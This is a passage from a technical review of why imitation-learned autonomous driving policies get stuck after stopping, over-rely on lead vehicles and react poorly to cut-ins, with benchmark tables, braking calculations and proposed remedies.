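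An empty road seems to make restarting harder. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a simple baseline policy on NoCrash in weather absent from its training data. Inertia ended 40% of its runs in the empty town, compared with 20% in regular traffic and 22% in dense traffic. They suggest that the movement of other vehicles changes the scene enough to restart a stalled car. If so, an adversary that forces a stop and then leaves the road empty creates the worst conditions for a restart, although this test contained no adversaries.

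### The dilemma over the speed input

The obvious fix is to withhold the speed, but a policy then can't tell how hard it has to brake. Stopping within a distance $d$ from a speed $v$ takes a constant deceleration of

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

To stop before an obstacle 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 m/s must brake hard, at 5 m/s², while a car travelling at 5 m/s needs only 1.25 m/s². A single camera image may look the same in both cases.

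Gerstenecker and colleagues left speed out of PlanT 2.0's inputs to avoid causal confusion, and as a result the planner misjudges braking distances.

Leaving out the speed input doesn't eliminate inertia, though. *TransFuser* (2022) tests a policy of the same name on Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes with dense traffic and scripted hazards. The policy's input covers a single moment and normally excludes speed. The researchers added a forced creep, in which the controller aims for 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds if the car has not moved for 55 seconds, unless the lidar detects something just in front. They then trained a second version with speed as an input. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with every infraction.

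| Speed input | Forced creep | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.35 | 78.28% | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | 56.68 | 92.28% | 0.62 |
| Yes | No | 37.34 | 64.27% | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 45.35 | 86.22% | 0.52 |

Adding speed as an input reduced route completion, as expected from the 2019 explanation. But even without the speed input, a push of at most six metres raised route completion by 14 percentage points, so the car must often have been stuck. The researchers suggest that the imbalance in the training data may be enough on its own to cause inertia. The image probably also contains cues for staying stopped, since a stationary car's camera tends to show a stop line or the back of another car. Policies that receive several past images can also detect that the car is stationary, which is why Chuang and colleagues could make moving cars stop by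 freezing the image history.

The dilemma may be specific to learning from recordings. *DriveMLP* reports closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving, for planners with and without data on the ego vehicle's state. Adding this data lowered the score of a cloned Transformer planner from 61.25 to 54.76, and that of a cloned version of the smaller DriveMLP network from 54.90 to 53.64. It raised the same small network's score from 78.79 to 90.38 when the network was trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, unlike in cloning, a planner that stays put for no reason is trained on the consequences. The ego state includes more than speed, so the result doesn't isolate inertia.

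Another option is to keep the speed input but limit where the planner uses it. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner that reasons about the scene and the car's own motion separately before combining the two. In tests on nuScenes, it relied less on the car's own state. These tests were open loop, however, so the plans were never carried out and the results can't show whether the car would get stuck after a stop.

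### Remedies and the collisions they can cause

A low stall rate is hard to interpret without the collision rate, because a policy that never stops has no inertia problem. For example, forced creeping lowered the infraction score from 0.65 to 0.52 in the version of TransFuser with a speed input. Much of that drop is probably because the car drove further and had more chances to commit infractions. At a constant infraction rate per kilometre, the longer drive alone would have lowered the score to about 0.56.

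The lidar check makes creeping safer, but using it all the time, and not only during creeping, lowered TransFuser's route completion from 73.84% to 58.55% on the CARLA leaderboard's secret routes. Its infraction score improved from 0.68 to 0.77.

#### Speed prediction

The 2019 remedy was to have the network also estimate the car's current speed from the image alone. The image-processing part then has to learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light, and the policy depends less on the measured speed. The table gives success rates on NoCrash.

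| Conditions | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | Empty | 92% | 97% |
| Training town and weather | Regular | 72% | 83% |
| Training town and weather | Dense | 28% | 42% |
| New town and weather | Empty | 66% | 90% |
| New town and weather | Regular | 54% | 56% |
| New town and weather | Dense | 13% | 24% |

The largest gain came in a town with no traffic to hit, which is consistent with fewer stalls. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars get stuck and said speed prediction was not a final solution.

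Cultrera and colleagues object that speed prediction leads to many collisions, probably because it overcompensates for inertia, but their own figures support this only weakly. In regular traffic and new weather, the policy with speed prediction collided in 22% of runs, compared with 11% for the policy they propose. But their simple baseline, which has no speed prediction, collided in 34%. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed prediction.

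#### Selecting causal variables

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to identify what determines the expert's speed. They compressed an overhead view of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers, using a method that encourages each number to describe a separate feature of the scene. They then applied a Granger causality test, keeping a number only if its past values improved the prediction of the expert's future speed. Two numbers passed, and both mostly described the cars in front and behind. A small network predicted the target speed from these two, while an existing imitation policy, DIM, supplied the path.

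One evaluation used 100 navigation tasks in CARLA's Town01 with ordinary traffic. A run counted as inertia if the car barely moved for at least 15 seconds before the time limit.

| Policy | Inertia | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DIM at constant speed | 0% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% |
| Full method, two selected variables | 6% | 14% |
| All 128 variables, no selection | 4% | 18% |
| Selection, but features left mixed together | 77% | 4% |

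The first and last rows show the two extremes. A car that never stops hits something in 71% of runs, while a car that hardly moves looks very safe. Samsami and colleagues therefore judge policies by the sum of the two rates.

The full method improved on DIM in both columns, but causal selection contributed little to the improvement. The total was 22% with all 128 variables and 20% with the selected two, a difference too small to mean much over 100 tasks. More of the gain probably came from a separate speed predictor that uses other cars' positions but not the ego vehicle's own speed. The Granger test also tests only prediction, so an effect of the driver's decision could pass it if the input left out the real reason for that decision. This input left out traffic lights.

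#### Predicting the reason for a stop

Cultrera and colleagues kept speed as an input to their policy, combining it with the last steering, throttle and brake values in a "state token" that passes through the network together with the image. A first stage predicts whether the car has to stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and a second stage uses that prediction to produce the driving commands. The label for a red light changes when the light does, so the first stage can't predict it just from the car being stationary. The researchers also added random noise to the speed and the other state values during training.

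In new weather, inertia failures were less frequent than with the single-stage baseline, falling from 40% to 8% in the empty town, from 20% to 2% in regular traffic, and from 22% to 4% in dense traffic. The collision rate in regular traffic also fell, from 34% to 11%.

Replacing the state token with random numbers while keeping the stop prediction reduced success in regular traffic under training conditions from 90% to 50%, which is also evidence against simply hiding the speed. The method needs labels that give the reason for every stop. A simulator can supply them, but ordinary recordings of human drivers don't contain them.

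#### Pushing a slow policy forward

Gao and colleagues had to counter stalling in a recent system because openpilot's planned speed decays towards zero in closed loop. When their policy lagged with nothing to yield to, the training target restored the speed of the human driver or of the surrounding traffic. The finished policy tended to get ahead instead, and it was ahead of the human driver in most of its front collisions. Gao and colleagues say this training rule and a minimum speed in the control software may have contributed, but they did not test either separately.

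### Standing still on Bench2Drive

Inertia may still affect commonly used baseline policies. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight driving systems on all of Bench2Drive's scripted routes and measured the share of time each car spent at or below 0.1 m/s. The table shows five of the systems. SparseDriveV2, a successor to SparseDrive, picks its plan from a fixed set of paths.

| System | Time stationary | Official comfort score | Corrected comfort score | Success rate |
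|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.64% | 45.95 | 37.21 | 17.89% |
| UniAD | 45.67% | 39.28 | 72.93 | 10.96% |
| SimLingo | 32.16% | 31.71 | 25.86 | 71.23% |
| PDM-Lite (rule-based expert) | 20.43% | 22.77 | 35.82 | 91.19% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.08% | 7.75 | 50.28 | 70.00% |

UniAD and VAD stood still nearly half the time, more than twice as long as the expert did. They also had the two highest official comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores of the eight systems.

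Bench2Drive calculates its comfort score in a misleading way. It divides each run into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within set limits. A stationary car always passes, while a moving car nearly always fails, partly because of programming errors such as comparing turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates look about 57 times too large. Across the eight systems, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance travelled, which reduced the correlation to 0.06.

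These stationary times are consistent with inertia but don't prove it. Some waiting is correct, as the expert's 20% shows, and a car that gets stuck for any reason keeps adding stationary seconds until the run ends. There are several other possible explanations:

- **Steering.** Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured UniAD and VAD with the default controller's steering substitution switched off. UniAD steers poorly without it, so it may have left its path and ended up against an obstacle.
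- **Navigation signals.** In training, the next route point was usually about 5 metres ahead. Bench2Drive's own planner put it a median of 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. The researchers corrected this before measuring stationary time, but only partly for VAD, whose route point was behind the car in 12.7% of frames.
- **Unused perception.** They noticed that UniAD perceives and forecasts well while its planning component makes little use of the results. Such a planner might not respond when the road clears, whatever its speed reading.
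- **Misperception.** Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 episodes in which their policy got stuck at traffic lights. When the light was green, the part of the image that the network relied on most resembled a red light from the training data in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. A car that mistakes green for red needs better recognition, and a remedy for inertia could send it through real red lights.

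Planners that aren't trained by imitation can also get stuck. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports tests of the largely hand-written planner in Baidu's Apollo driving system. In one case, the car failed to set off again after stopping near a stop sign. A failed lane change had made the system compute a new route and clear its planning history when the front of the car was already over the stop line, so it no longer treated the scene as one with a stop sign. In another case, the car stayed behind a stopped vehicle near an intersection, although according to Apollo's documentation it should find another route after a long wait.

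## Over-reliance on the lead vehicle

A driver waiting in a queue usually sets off when the car ahead does. In recorded traffic, this cue is so reliable that a cloned policy can learn to take its speed from the lead vehicle and to treat a moving lead vehicle as proof that the road is clear. There is less direct evidence for this failure than for inertia or the copycat problem. Researchers have attacked one cloned policy with braking lead vehicles and inserted stationary cars ahead of several other cloned policies. They still mostly have to infer how such policies behave behind a car that runs a red light or swerves away from an obstacle.

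### Why the lead vehicle is a tempting cue

Two cars in the same lane meet the same lights, queues and hazards a second or two apart. When a light turns red, the lead vehicle brakes, and the expert behind it brakes too, partly for the light and partly for the car. Because the light makes both cars brake, the lead vehicle's speed predicts the expert's speed even when the expert is responding to the light rather than the car.

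Suppose an expert arrives at 100 red lights, and at 85 of them another car has already stopped ahead. A policy that ignores lights and matches the car ahead gets those 85 right. Only the other 15 arrivals penalize it during training for ignoring the light. The light is also much harder to detect than the car, since it fills only a few pixels of the image, as Chuang and colleagues point out. Some policies, including the planner by Samsami and colleagues, receive no information about the light at all.

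A hidden common cause can also mislead a policy about how other drivers will react. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which drone recordings of highways don't show indicator lights. A slower car ahead in the next lane signals, the driver behind slows down, and the slower car moves over. Without the indicator, the data seem to show that the slower car moves over only if the driver behind slows down. A policy that relied on this pattern might keep its speed, expecting that to stop the slower car from moving over, and crash.

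### Following a car and trusting it

In ordinary car-following, the driver treats the lead vehicle as an obstacle, keeping a gap and braking when it shrinks too fast. The gap is often measured as a time headway, which is the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the follower's speed. It also makes sense to slow down when the lead vehicle brakes for no visible reason, because its driver may have seen something that the follower can't see past the vehicle.

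It is unsafe for a policy to infer that it can proceed because the lead vehicle is moving, since this shows only that the lead driver decided to keep moving. The table compares the correct action at a junction with that of a policy that follows the lead vehicle instead of the traffic light.

| Light | Lead vehicle | Correct action | Stand-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Drives on | Drive | Drives |
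| Green | Stops | Stop | Stops |
| Red | Stops | Stop | Stops |
| Red | Drives on | Stop | Drives |
| Red | None | Stop | Probably drives |

The two policies differ only in the last two rows. Recordings of law-abiding traffic contain few examples of a lead vehicle driving through a red light, but an adversary can produce one at will.

### A lead vehicle that brakes or oscillates

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, used an optimised lead vehicle in an early closed-loop attack on a small network that controlled a car's gas and brake pedals on a simulated highway. The network was trained to imitate the simulator's default driver, whose target headway is 2 seconds. Its only inputs were its own speed, its speed relative to the lead vehicle, and the headway.

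The adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the lead vehicle. Its reward at each step was one divided by the headway, capped at 100, so the reward rose as the follower got closer. Kuutti and colleagues limited its speed to 12–30 m/s and its acceleration to between −6 and +2 m/s², aiming to keep every collision avoidable.

A rough calculation supports those limits for a single hard brake. At 30 m/s, a 2-second headway is a gap of 60 metres. If the lead vehicle brakes to 12 m/s at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard to the same speed half a second later, the gap shrinks by $(30-12)\times 0.5=9$ metres. On a slippery road where the follower can manage only 3.9 m/s², it shrinks by about 23 metres. A follower that starts with the intended headway has plenty of room in both cases.

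The cloned policy had no collisions in ordinary highway traffic. Kuutti and colleagues then trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each, and it collided in an average of 800 episodes per adversary.

To make the policy more robust, it was trained at the same time as its adversaries, with a penalty for departing from the original policy's actions. The table shows the results for different numbers of training adversaries. In the two versions with a fixed adversary, the adversary had stopped learning.

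| Policy | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, new adversaries | Mean headway, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 800 | 1.99 s |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 21.08 s |
| One fixed adversary | 55 | 2,490 | 3.30 s |
| 1 learning adversary | 0 | 1,150 | 2.02 s |
| 5 learning adversaries | 0 | 456 | 1.99 s |
| 10 learning adversaries | 0 | 224 | 1.99 s |
| 25 learning adversaries | 0 | 78 | 1.99 s |
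| 50 learning adversaries | 0 | 320 | 1.99 s |

Training against 25 adversaries cut collisions by about 90% without changing how the policy drove in ordinary traffic. Training against a single adversary made the policy easier to attack, apparently because it learned to counter only one style of driving. The version with no collisions avoided them by staying an average of 585 metres behind the car in front. Training against 50 adversaries worked less well than training against 25, and Kuutti and colleagues suspect this is because the total number of training episodes was fixed, which left less experience with each adversary.

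ARC is good evidence that an adversarial lead vehicle can make a cloned car-following policy crash, but weak evidence that the policy over-relies on that vehicle. The network received no information about lights or the road ahead, so it couldn't have used the lead vehicle as a substitute for them. Covariate shift is a better explanation. The ordinary tests, which resembled the training conditions, used lead vehicles travelling at 17 to 40 m/s, while the adversaries could slow to 12 m/s. Retraining on the same three inputs also removed most of the collisions, so those inputs must have contained enough information to avoid them.

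The adversaries could alternate between braking and accelerating, but the collision counts don't distinguish crashes caused by this oscillation from those caused by a single hard brake. Cloned followers can handle oscillation well. In *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022), a cloned policy smoothed stop-and-go waves in simulated traffic almost exactly as well as its expert, and both reduced speed fluctuations by about 60% compared with human-driven traffic. Those waves came from ordinary simulated drivers, however, and an adversary could choose a rhythm that the policy handles less well.

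### A lead vehicle that runs a red light

The red-light case is an inference from how poorly some cloned policies respond to lights in general. In CARLA's dense NoCrash traffic, Chuang and colleagues found that between 30.6% and 66.3% of junction crossings took place on green, depending on the training method. A car that ignored the lights would still cross on green some of the time, so the lowest figure suggests that the light had little influence on that policy. But the figures combine all crossings, so they don't show how many cars were following another vehicle through.

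Common benchmarks also give researchers little reason to look for this failure. Codevilla and colleagues explain that NoCrash doesn't end a run when the car passes a red light unless a collision follows. The nuPlan score excludes red-light violations. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a training reward for obeying lights cut a policy's violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six of its nuPlan scores.

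Optimised attacks like KING are unlikely to reveal the problem either, because they are designed to cause collisions between the ego vehicle and an adversary. If the adversary leads the ego vehicle through a red light, any crash will most likely be with crossing traffic rather than the adversary.

### A lead vehicle that uncovers a stopped car

In a cut-out, the lead vehicle changes lane and reveals an obstacle that it had been hiding. The distance that the ego vehicle needs to stop is

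$$d=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_d$ the delay before it brakes, and $a$ its deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this gives $7.5+18.75=26.25$ metres. If the stopped car comes into view 40 metres ahead, the ego vehicle has 13.75 metres to spare.

If the ego vehicle holds its old speed for one more second, it travels another 15 metres, which is more than the whole margin, and hits the stopped car at about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). A policy that slows only for the lead vehicle might even speed up once that vehicle has gone. If the ego vehicle gains 2 m/s during that extra second and then brakes after the same half-second delay, it hits the stopped car at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

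Headway matters as much as reaction. If the ego vehicle follows with a headway of 2 seconds and a 4.5-metre lead vehicle swerves away 10 metres before a stopped car, the stopped car is about 45 metres from the ego vehicle. With a headway of 1 second, it is only about 30 metres away, and the margin falls to roughly 3 metres, or 0.2 seconds at that speed. Following too closely may therefore cause a crash even if the policy reacts as soon as it sees the stopped car.

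Researchers have used cut-outs to test other parts of driving systems. *Zhuyi* (2022), which estimates how often an automated vehicle must process its sensor data, includes a cut-out that reveals a static obstacle. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) uses a milder version in which the revealed car is moving at 30 mph (48 km/h). With the delay and braking assumed above, an ego vehicle travelling at 50 mph would need a gap of about 11 metres to slow to that car's speed, but about 53 metres to stop behind a stationary one. Neither test was designed to show whether a cloned policy takes a moving lead vehicle to mean that the road is clear.

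The closest measurements are of how models respond once a stationary car is in view. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted one into real camera images, 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead on the path the recorded car had taken. It changed only the pixels of the inserted car and its shadow, then compared each model's plans with and without them. The tests were open loop, so a late correction could not help.

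Two of the models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, write a short line of reasoning before planning a path. In scenes from a dataset used in their training, this reasoning described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases, respectively. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning most often switched to an instruction to keep its distance, which suits a moving car but not a stopped one. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training may have biased the models towards treating lead vehicles as moving. With the car 2 seconds ahead, making it visible to the model raised the share of collision-free plans by about 25 percentage points for each of the two. In scenes from another dataset, NAVSIM, the four other models tested gained at most 5.6 points.

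These results are consistent with over-reliance on moving lead vehicles, but the models' stated reasoning is weak evidence of what their plans depend on. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side named in its reasoning in only 71 of 155 cases.

Three of the other models receive a single camera image, in which a stopped car and a moving one can look the same. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested one of these, ReCogDrive, without inserting objects. In 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead, they changed only the ego vehicle's reported speed, so that it appeared to be on course for a collision. Only 6.8% of the plans from the version trained by imitation were safe. Brief further training on edited scenes, with artificial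 braking paths as targets, raised this to 54.2%.

The further training did not change the image-processing part of ReCogDrive, so that part probably already detected the blocked path. The original demonstrations may have contained too little hard braking for the planner to learn when to brake hard. If so, this failure is another case of missing demonstrations, not necessarily a shortcut.

### Removing vehicles from the scene

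A more direct test is to remove a vehicle and see whether the plan changes. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to models that forecast the path of a recorded automated vehicle. This task is close to what a cloned planner does, but the study did not use the forecasts to control a vehicle.

Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them thought it influenced the vehicle. On average, only 13% of road users counted as causal. The forecast error was the distance between the recorded path and the closest of six forecasts. Removing all the non-causal road users changed this error by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the model, although the correct path should have stayed the same.

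The models responded more to causal road users, the ones the recorded driver had reacted to, than to others. Averaged across models, removing the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 metres for removing an equal number of non-causal ones. Yet for one model, removing the causal road users made the forecast more accurate in 42.7% of examples, so the model was apparently making poor use of them in many scenes.

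Some forecasts broke the rules of the road map once the non-causal vehicles were removed. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models had been using the other vehicles to infer where they could drive, even though their input included the map. This is the best evidence that learned driving models use traffic as a substitute for road information, but it concerns traffic in general. In a queue, labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead as causal, and the results don't separate that car from other causal road users.

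Removal tests can miss a cause of the ego vehicle's behavior when another cause is sufficient, which matters particularly for lead vehicles. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call a road user or traffic light active if the ego vehicle would have behaved differently without it. When the ego vehicle waits behind another car at a red light, removing either the car or the light may change nothing, because the other is still a reason to stop. Removing both would change the ego vehicle's behavior. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) raises a similar objection to *Causal Agents*, which labels road users individually but removes them in groups. Some of the changes that Roelofs and colleagues measured may therefore have been correct responses.

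Training on scenes without the lead vehicle is a possible remedy. *Pluto* (2024) trains an imitation-learned planner to distinguish original scenes from altered ones, such as scenes with the leading vehicles removed. *AlignDrive* (2026) argues that such changes affect planning only indirectly, and instead adjusts how far the car should travel to fit the altered traffic. Removing the lead vehicle at a red light would help only if the training target were still to stop. Otherwise, the policy could learn to depend on the lead vehicle even more.

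The most informative edit would keep the light red and make the lead vehicle drive through it. This would be easy to try on PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker et al.), which represents a red light as a box at the stop line. A planner that follows the light would still stop at the line, while one that relies on the lead vehicle would plan to follow it across.

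## Poor reactions to cut-ins and right-of-way violations

A vehicle that cuts in becomes the new lead vehicle, usually at a much shorter distance than the ego vehicle would normally keep. To avoid a crash, a policy has to detect the lateral motion, predict that the vehicle will enter the lane, select whether to brake or make room, and then brake hard enough. A cloned policy can fail at any of these steps, and a collision count doesn't show which step failed.

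### The stages of a cut-in

Zeng and colleagues accept a generated cut-in scenario only if the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash, so they must define when it could have started to respond. They treat a cut-in as observable once the other vehicle has been more than 0.5 metres to one side of its original line for 0.4 seconds, and they allow another 0.6 seconds before the ego vehicle responds. If the other vehicle moves sideways at 1.6 m/s, the response starts about 1.3 seconds into the manoeuvre. By then the other vehicle has covered 2.1 of the 3.5 metres between typical lane centres and is already partly in the ego vehicle's path.

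The early signs of a cut-in are easy to miss. A car traveling at 15 m/s and moving sideways at 1.6 m/s points only about 6 degrees away from the lane direction. PlanT 2.0 receives each vehicle's angle and speed but no past positions, so it must rely mostly on this small angle. Camera-based policies first have to estimate the angle, which HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often got wrong for unusually parked cars. The same error on a car starting to pull out would hide the first sign of movement, although no one has tested this.

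Cut-ins are hard to predict because most vehicles in the next lane stay there. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) examines models that jointly forecast the paths of several road users. These models can suffer from mode collapse, in which they predict only the most likely outcome. Some still mispredicted an interaction between two road users just before its outcome became inevitable.

Braking is usually the right response to a cut-in, but it may not help if the other vehicle is alongside. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) reports 3,620 simulated cut-ins with each of four rule-based driver models. Depending on the model, 266 to 538 of these (7% to 15%) ended in a collision, and in some of them the other vehicle hit the ego vehicle from the side. Some cut-in crashes would therefore happen to a well-designed conventional system too, so they are weak evidence of a flaw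 in imitation learning.

How hard the policy has to brake depends mostly on what the other vehicle does next. Suppose the ego vehicle is going 12 m/s when another vehicle enters its lane 10 metres ahead at 8 m/s. If the ego vehicle reacts after 0.6 seconds, it needs to brake at only about 1.1 m/s². If the other vehicle brakes to a stop at 4.5 m/s² as soon as it enters the lane, the ego vehicle needs to brake at about 7.3 m/s², close to the 8 m/s² that Zeng and colleagues take as the limit of tyre friction.

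A policy that predicts waypoints may brake too gently even if it copies the expert accurately. Gerstenecker and colleagues explain in their work on PlanT 2.0 that waypoints show the speed the expert's vehicle reached, not the expert's target speed. An expert braking to a stop from 10 m/s at 8 m/s² is still moving at 6 m/s after half a second. A controller that takes 6 m/s as its target may brake more gently than the expert did. A more advanced controller could correct this.

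### PlanT 2.0 and the parked car

In one of CARLA's scripted scenarios, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle and forces it to brake. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 had learned to brake before the parked car moved.

PlanT 2.0 is trained to predict waypoints for the next two seconds, so the target for a moment just before a parked car pulls out already includes the expert's braking. Nothing has happened yet to justify braking, but CARLA arranges the parked cars in a way that is unique to this scenario, so a planner can lower its training error by recognising the arrangement and predicting the slowdown.

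The early braking changes the scenario because CARLA times the parked car's release based on the ego vehicle's speed. For example, if the car were set to pull out when the ego vehicle is two seconds away at its current speed, it would pull out 20 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. If the planner had already slowed to 2.5 m/s, the car would pull out only 5 metres ahead.

The expert doesn't brake early, so no demonstration contains such a late cut-in. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0 in this situation by moving the ego vehicle towards the parked car in one recorded scene. The planner correctly predicted lower speeds as the distance shrank to about 6 metres. Below that distance, it ignored the car and predicted normal driving at 36 km/h. The most similar training examples are probably of ordinary parked cars, which the expert passes at full speed.

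PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the ego vehicle's speed as input, so it can predict 36 km/h when the vehicle has almost stopped. The controller can then accelerate towards a parked car just as that car is about to pull out. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw this behaviour cause collisions in closed loop, but they don't report how many.

The crash depends on both a shortcut and covariate shift. If the planner had not learned to recognise the parked cars, it would have arrived at its usual speed and met a cut-in with familiar timing. The early braking would probably have delayed it by only a few seconds if its training data had included late cut-ins. Training on scenes where the same cars stay parked should weaken the shortcut, and adding late cut-ins should prepare the planner for the unfamiliar state. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied timing and a less predictable expert, but they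 did not retrain the planner to test this.

The trigger is specific to CARLA, and the planner showed similar anticipation in other parked-vehicle scenarios without crashing. Something similar could still happen on a real road, where a driver waiting to pull out may take an approaching car's braking as a signal to go, and pull out later and closer than if the car had kept its speed.

### Averaging between braking and going

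Before a cut-in is certain, the same scene can lead to two different actions by the expert. Suppose that in 30% of such scenes the expert brakes and has travelled 5 metres after two seconds, while in the other 70% it keeps going and has travelled 20 metres. A policy that predicts a single distance $x$ and learns from squared error will predict the mean:

$$0.3\times 5+0.7\times 20=15.5\text{ metres}$$

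With absolute error, the average loss for any $x$ between 5 and 20 is

$$0.3\,(x-5)+0.7\,(20-x)=12.5-0.4x$$

This distance is smallest at $x=20$, where it is 4.5 metres. The first policy slows down slightly, and the second doesn't slow down at all. If the other vehicle stops 12 metres ahead, both plans hit it.

A policy trained on absolute error brakes only when the probability of a cut-in exceeds 50%, because the loss doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. A careful driver would brake at a much lower probability. If a crash is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and braking would prevent it, braking is worthwhile once the probability exceeds about 1%. The policy can still change its plan as the cut-in becomes more obvious, but by then it has less room to brake.

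Jaeger and colleagues found this kind of averaging in TransFuser. Their expert drove at one of four target speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 in intersections, 7 near pedestrians and 0 when stopping. TransFuser's waypoints implied speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. TransFuser was trained to minimize absolute error, which would not give a blend in the example above. But in real recordings the expert starts braking at different moments, so its positions after two seconds are spread out and the median can fall anywhere between the extremes.

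The averaging helped in one scene where a cyclist might cut in or yield. TransFuser slowed down because the outcome was uncertain, and when the cyclist cut in, the lower speed let the car stop in time.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained the network to predict a path and a probability for each target speed. They compared two ways of choosing the speed on 16 CARLA routes with scripted hazards and no optimised adversaries:

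| Source of the target speed | Collisions with vehicles per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.70 | 49 |
| Most likely speed | 1.25 | 40 |
| Average speed, weighted by probability | 0.83 | 50 |

The last two rows differ only in how the controller uses the predicted probabilities. Always taking the most likely speed led to about 50% more collisions than averaging, presumably because the most likely action before a conflict is usually to keep going. But averaging is a crude form of caution, because it slows the car in proportion to how often the expert braked in similar scenes, regardless of how much room is left.

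### Planners with several candidate trajectories

Many newer planners output several candidate trajectories and choose one. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) attributes this change to the limits of a single trajectory, which can't represent several valid options and leaves nothing to compare the chosen behaviour with.

*PlanWAM* (2026) uses a loss that avoids averaging. For each recorded scene, training corrects only the candidate that is closest to what the expert did. Slightly simplified, the loss is

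$$\mathcal{L}=\min_{1\le k\le K}\|\tau_k-\tau^*\|_1$$

where $\tau_k$ is candidate $k$ of $K$ and $\tau^*$ is the expert's trajectory. In the example above, one candidate can settle at 5 metres and another at 20, which brings the loss down to zero.

The planner still has to choose between the candidates. If it has learned only how often the expert took each option, it will choose 20 metres, because the expert did so 70% of the time. Taking the most likely speed follows the same rule, and it had the highest collision rate in the test by Jaeger and colleagues. Using candidates can therefore remove both the averaging and the caution it accidentally produced. PlanWAM tries to avoid this by simulating every candidate during training and learning to predict outcomes such as collisions.

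The candidate trajectories may also not include a suitable one. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes how a plain diffusion planner, which turns random noise into trajectories, can produce nearly the same trajectory from any noise because each training scene shows it only one. DiffusionDrive counters this by starting from typical paths, but the results from each path can still collapse into a single trajectory. *CLOVER* (2026) similarly warns that training on a single recorded trajectory can leave out alternatives such as yielding or braking. Both papers propose competing planners, and stressing these weaknesses helps the case for them.

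Having candidate trajectories is not enough to prevent collisions in closed-loop tests. Seyam and colleagues measured collision rates of 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP's scripted hazards, which don't include cut-ins. Further training on generated critical scenes lowered these rates to 12.2% and 19.2%. Both planners could evidently learn to avoid many of the crashes, so much of the problem was in the original training data.

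### Scoring speeds instead of copying them

Another option is to stop imitating the expert's speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) keeps imitation for the path but trains the planner to score seven speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. The training target for the collision score is computed by moving the ego vehicle along its predicted path at each speed while other road users follow their recorded motion. A speed gets the full score if the vehicle stays at least 1 metre from all of them and zero if the distance falls to 0.1 metres. Separate scores cover traffic lights and stop signs. The controller chooses among the speeds that pass every check and brakes if none do.

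They added this method to UniAD, VAD and TFv6, the high-scoring policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained. The table shows success rates on three groups of Bench2Drive's scripted scenarios. Each group combines several kinds of scenario, so no rate is for cut-ins alone.

| Planner | How it learns speed | Merging | Emergency braking | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Imitation | 14.10% | 21.67% | 10.00% |
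| UniAD | Scoring | 31.25% | 68.33% | 40.00% |
| VAD | Imitation | 8.11% | 18.64% | 20.00% |
| VAD | Scoring | 40.00% | 55.00% | 60.00% |
| TFv6 | Imitation | 72.50% | 91.66% | 40.00% |
| TFv6 | Scoring | 71.25% | 75.00% | 50.00% |

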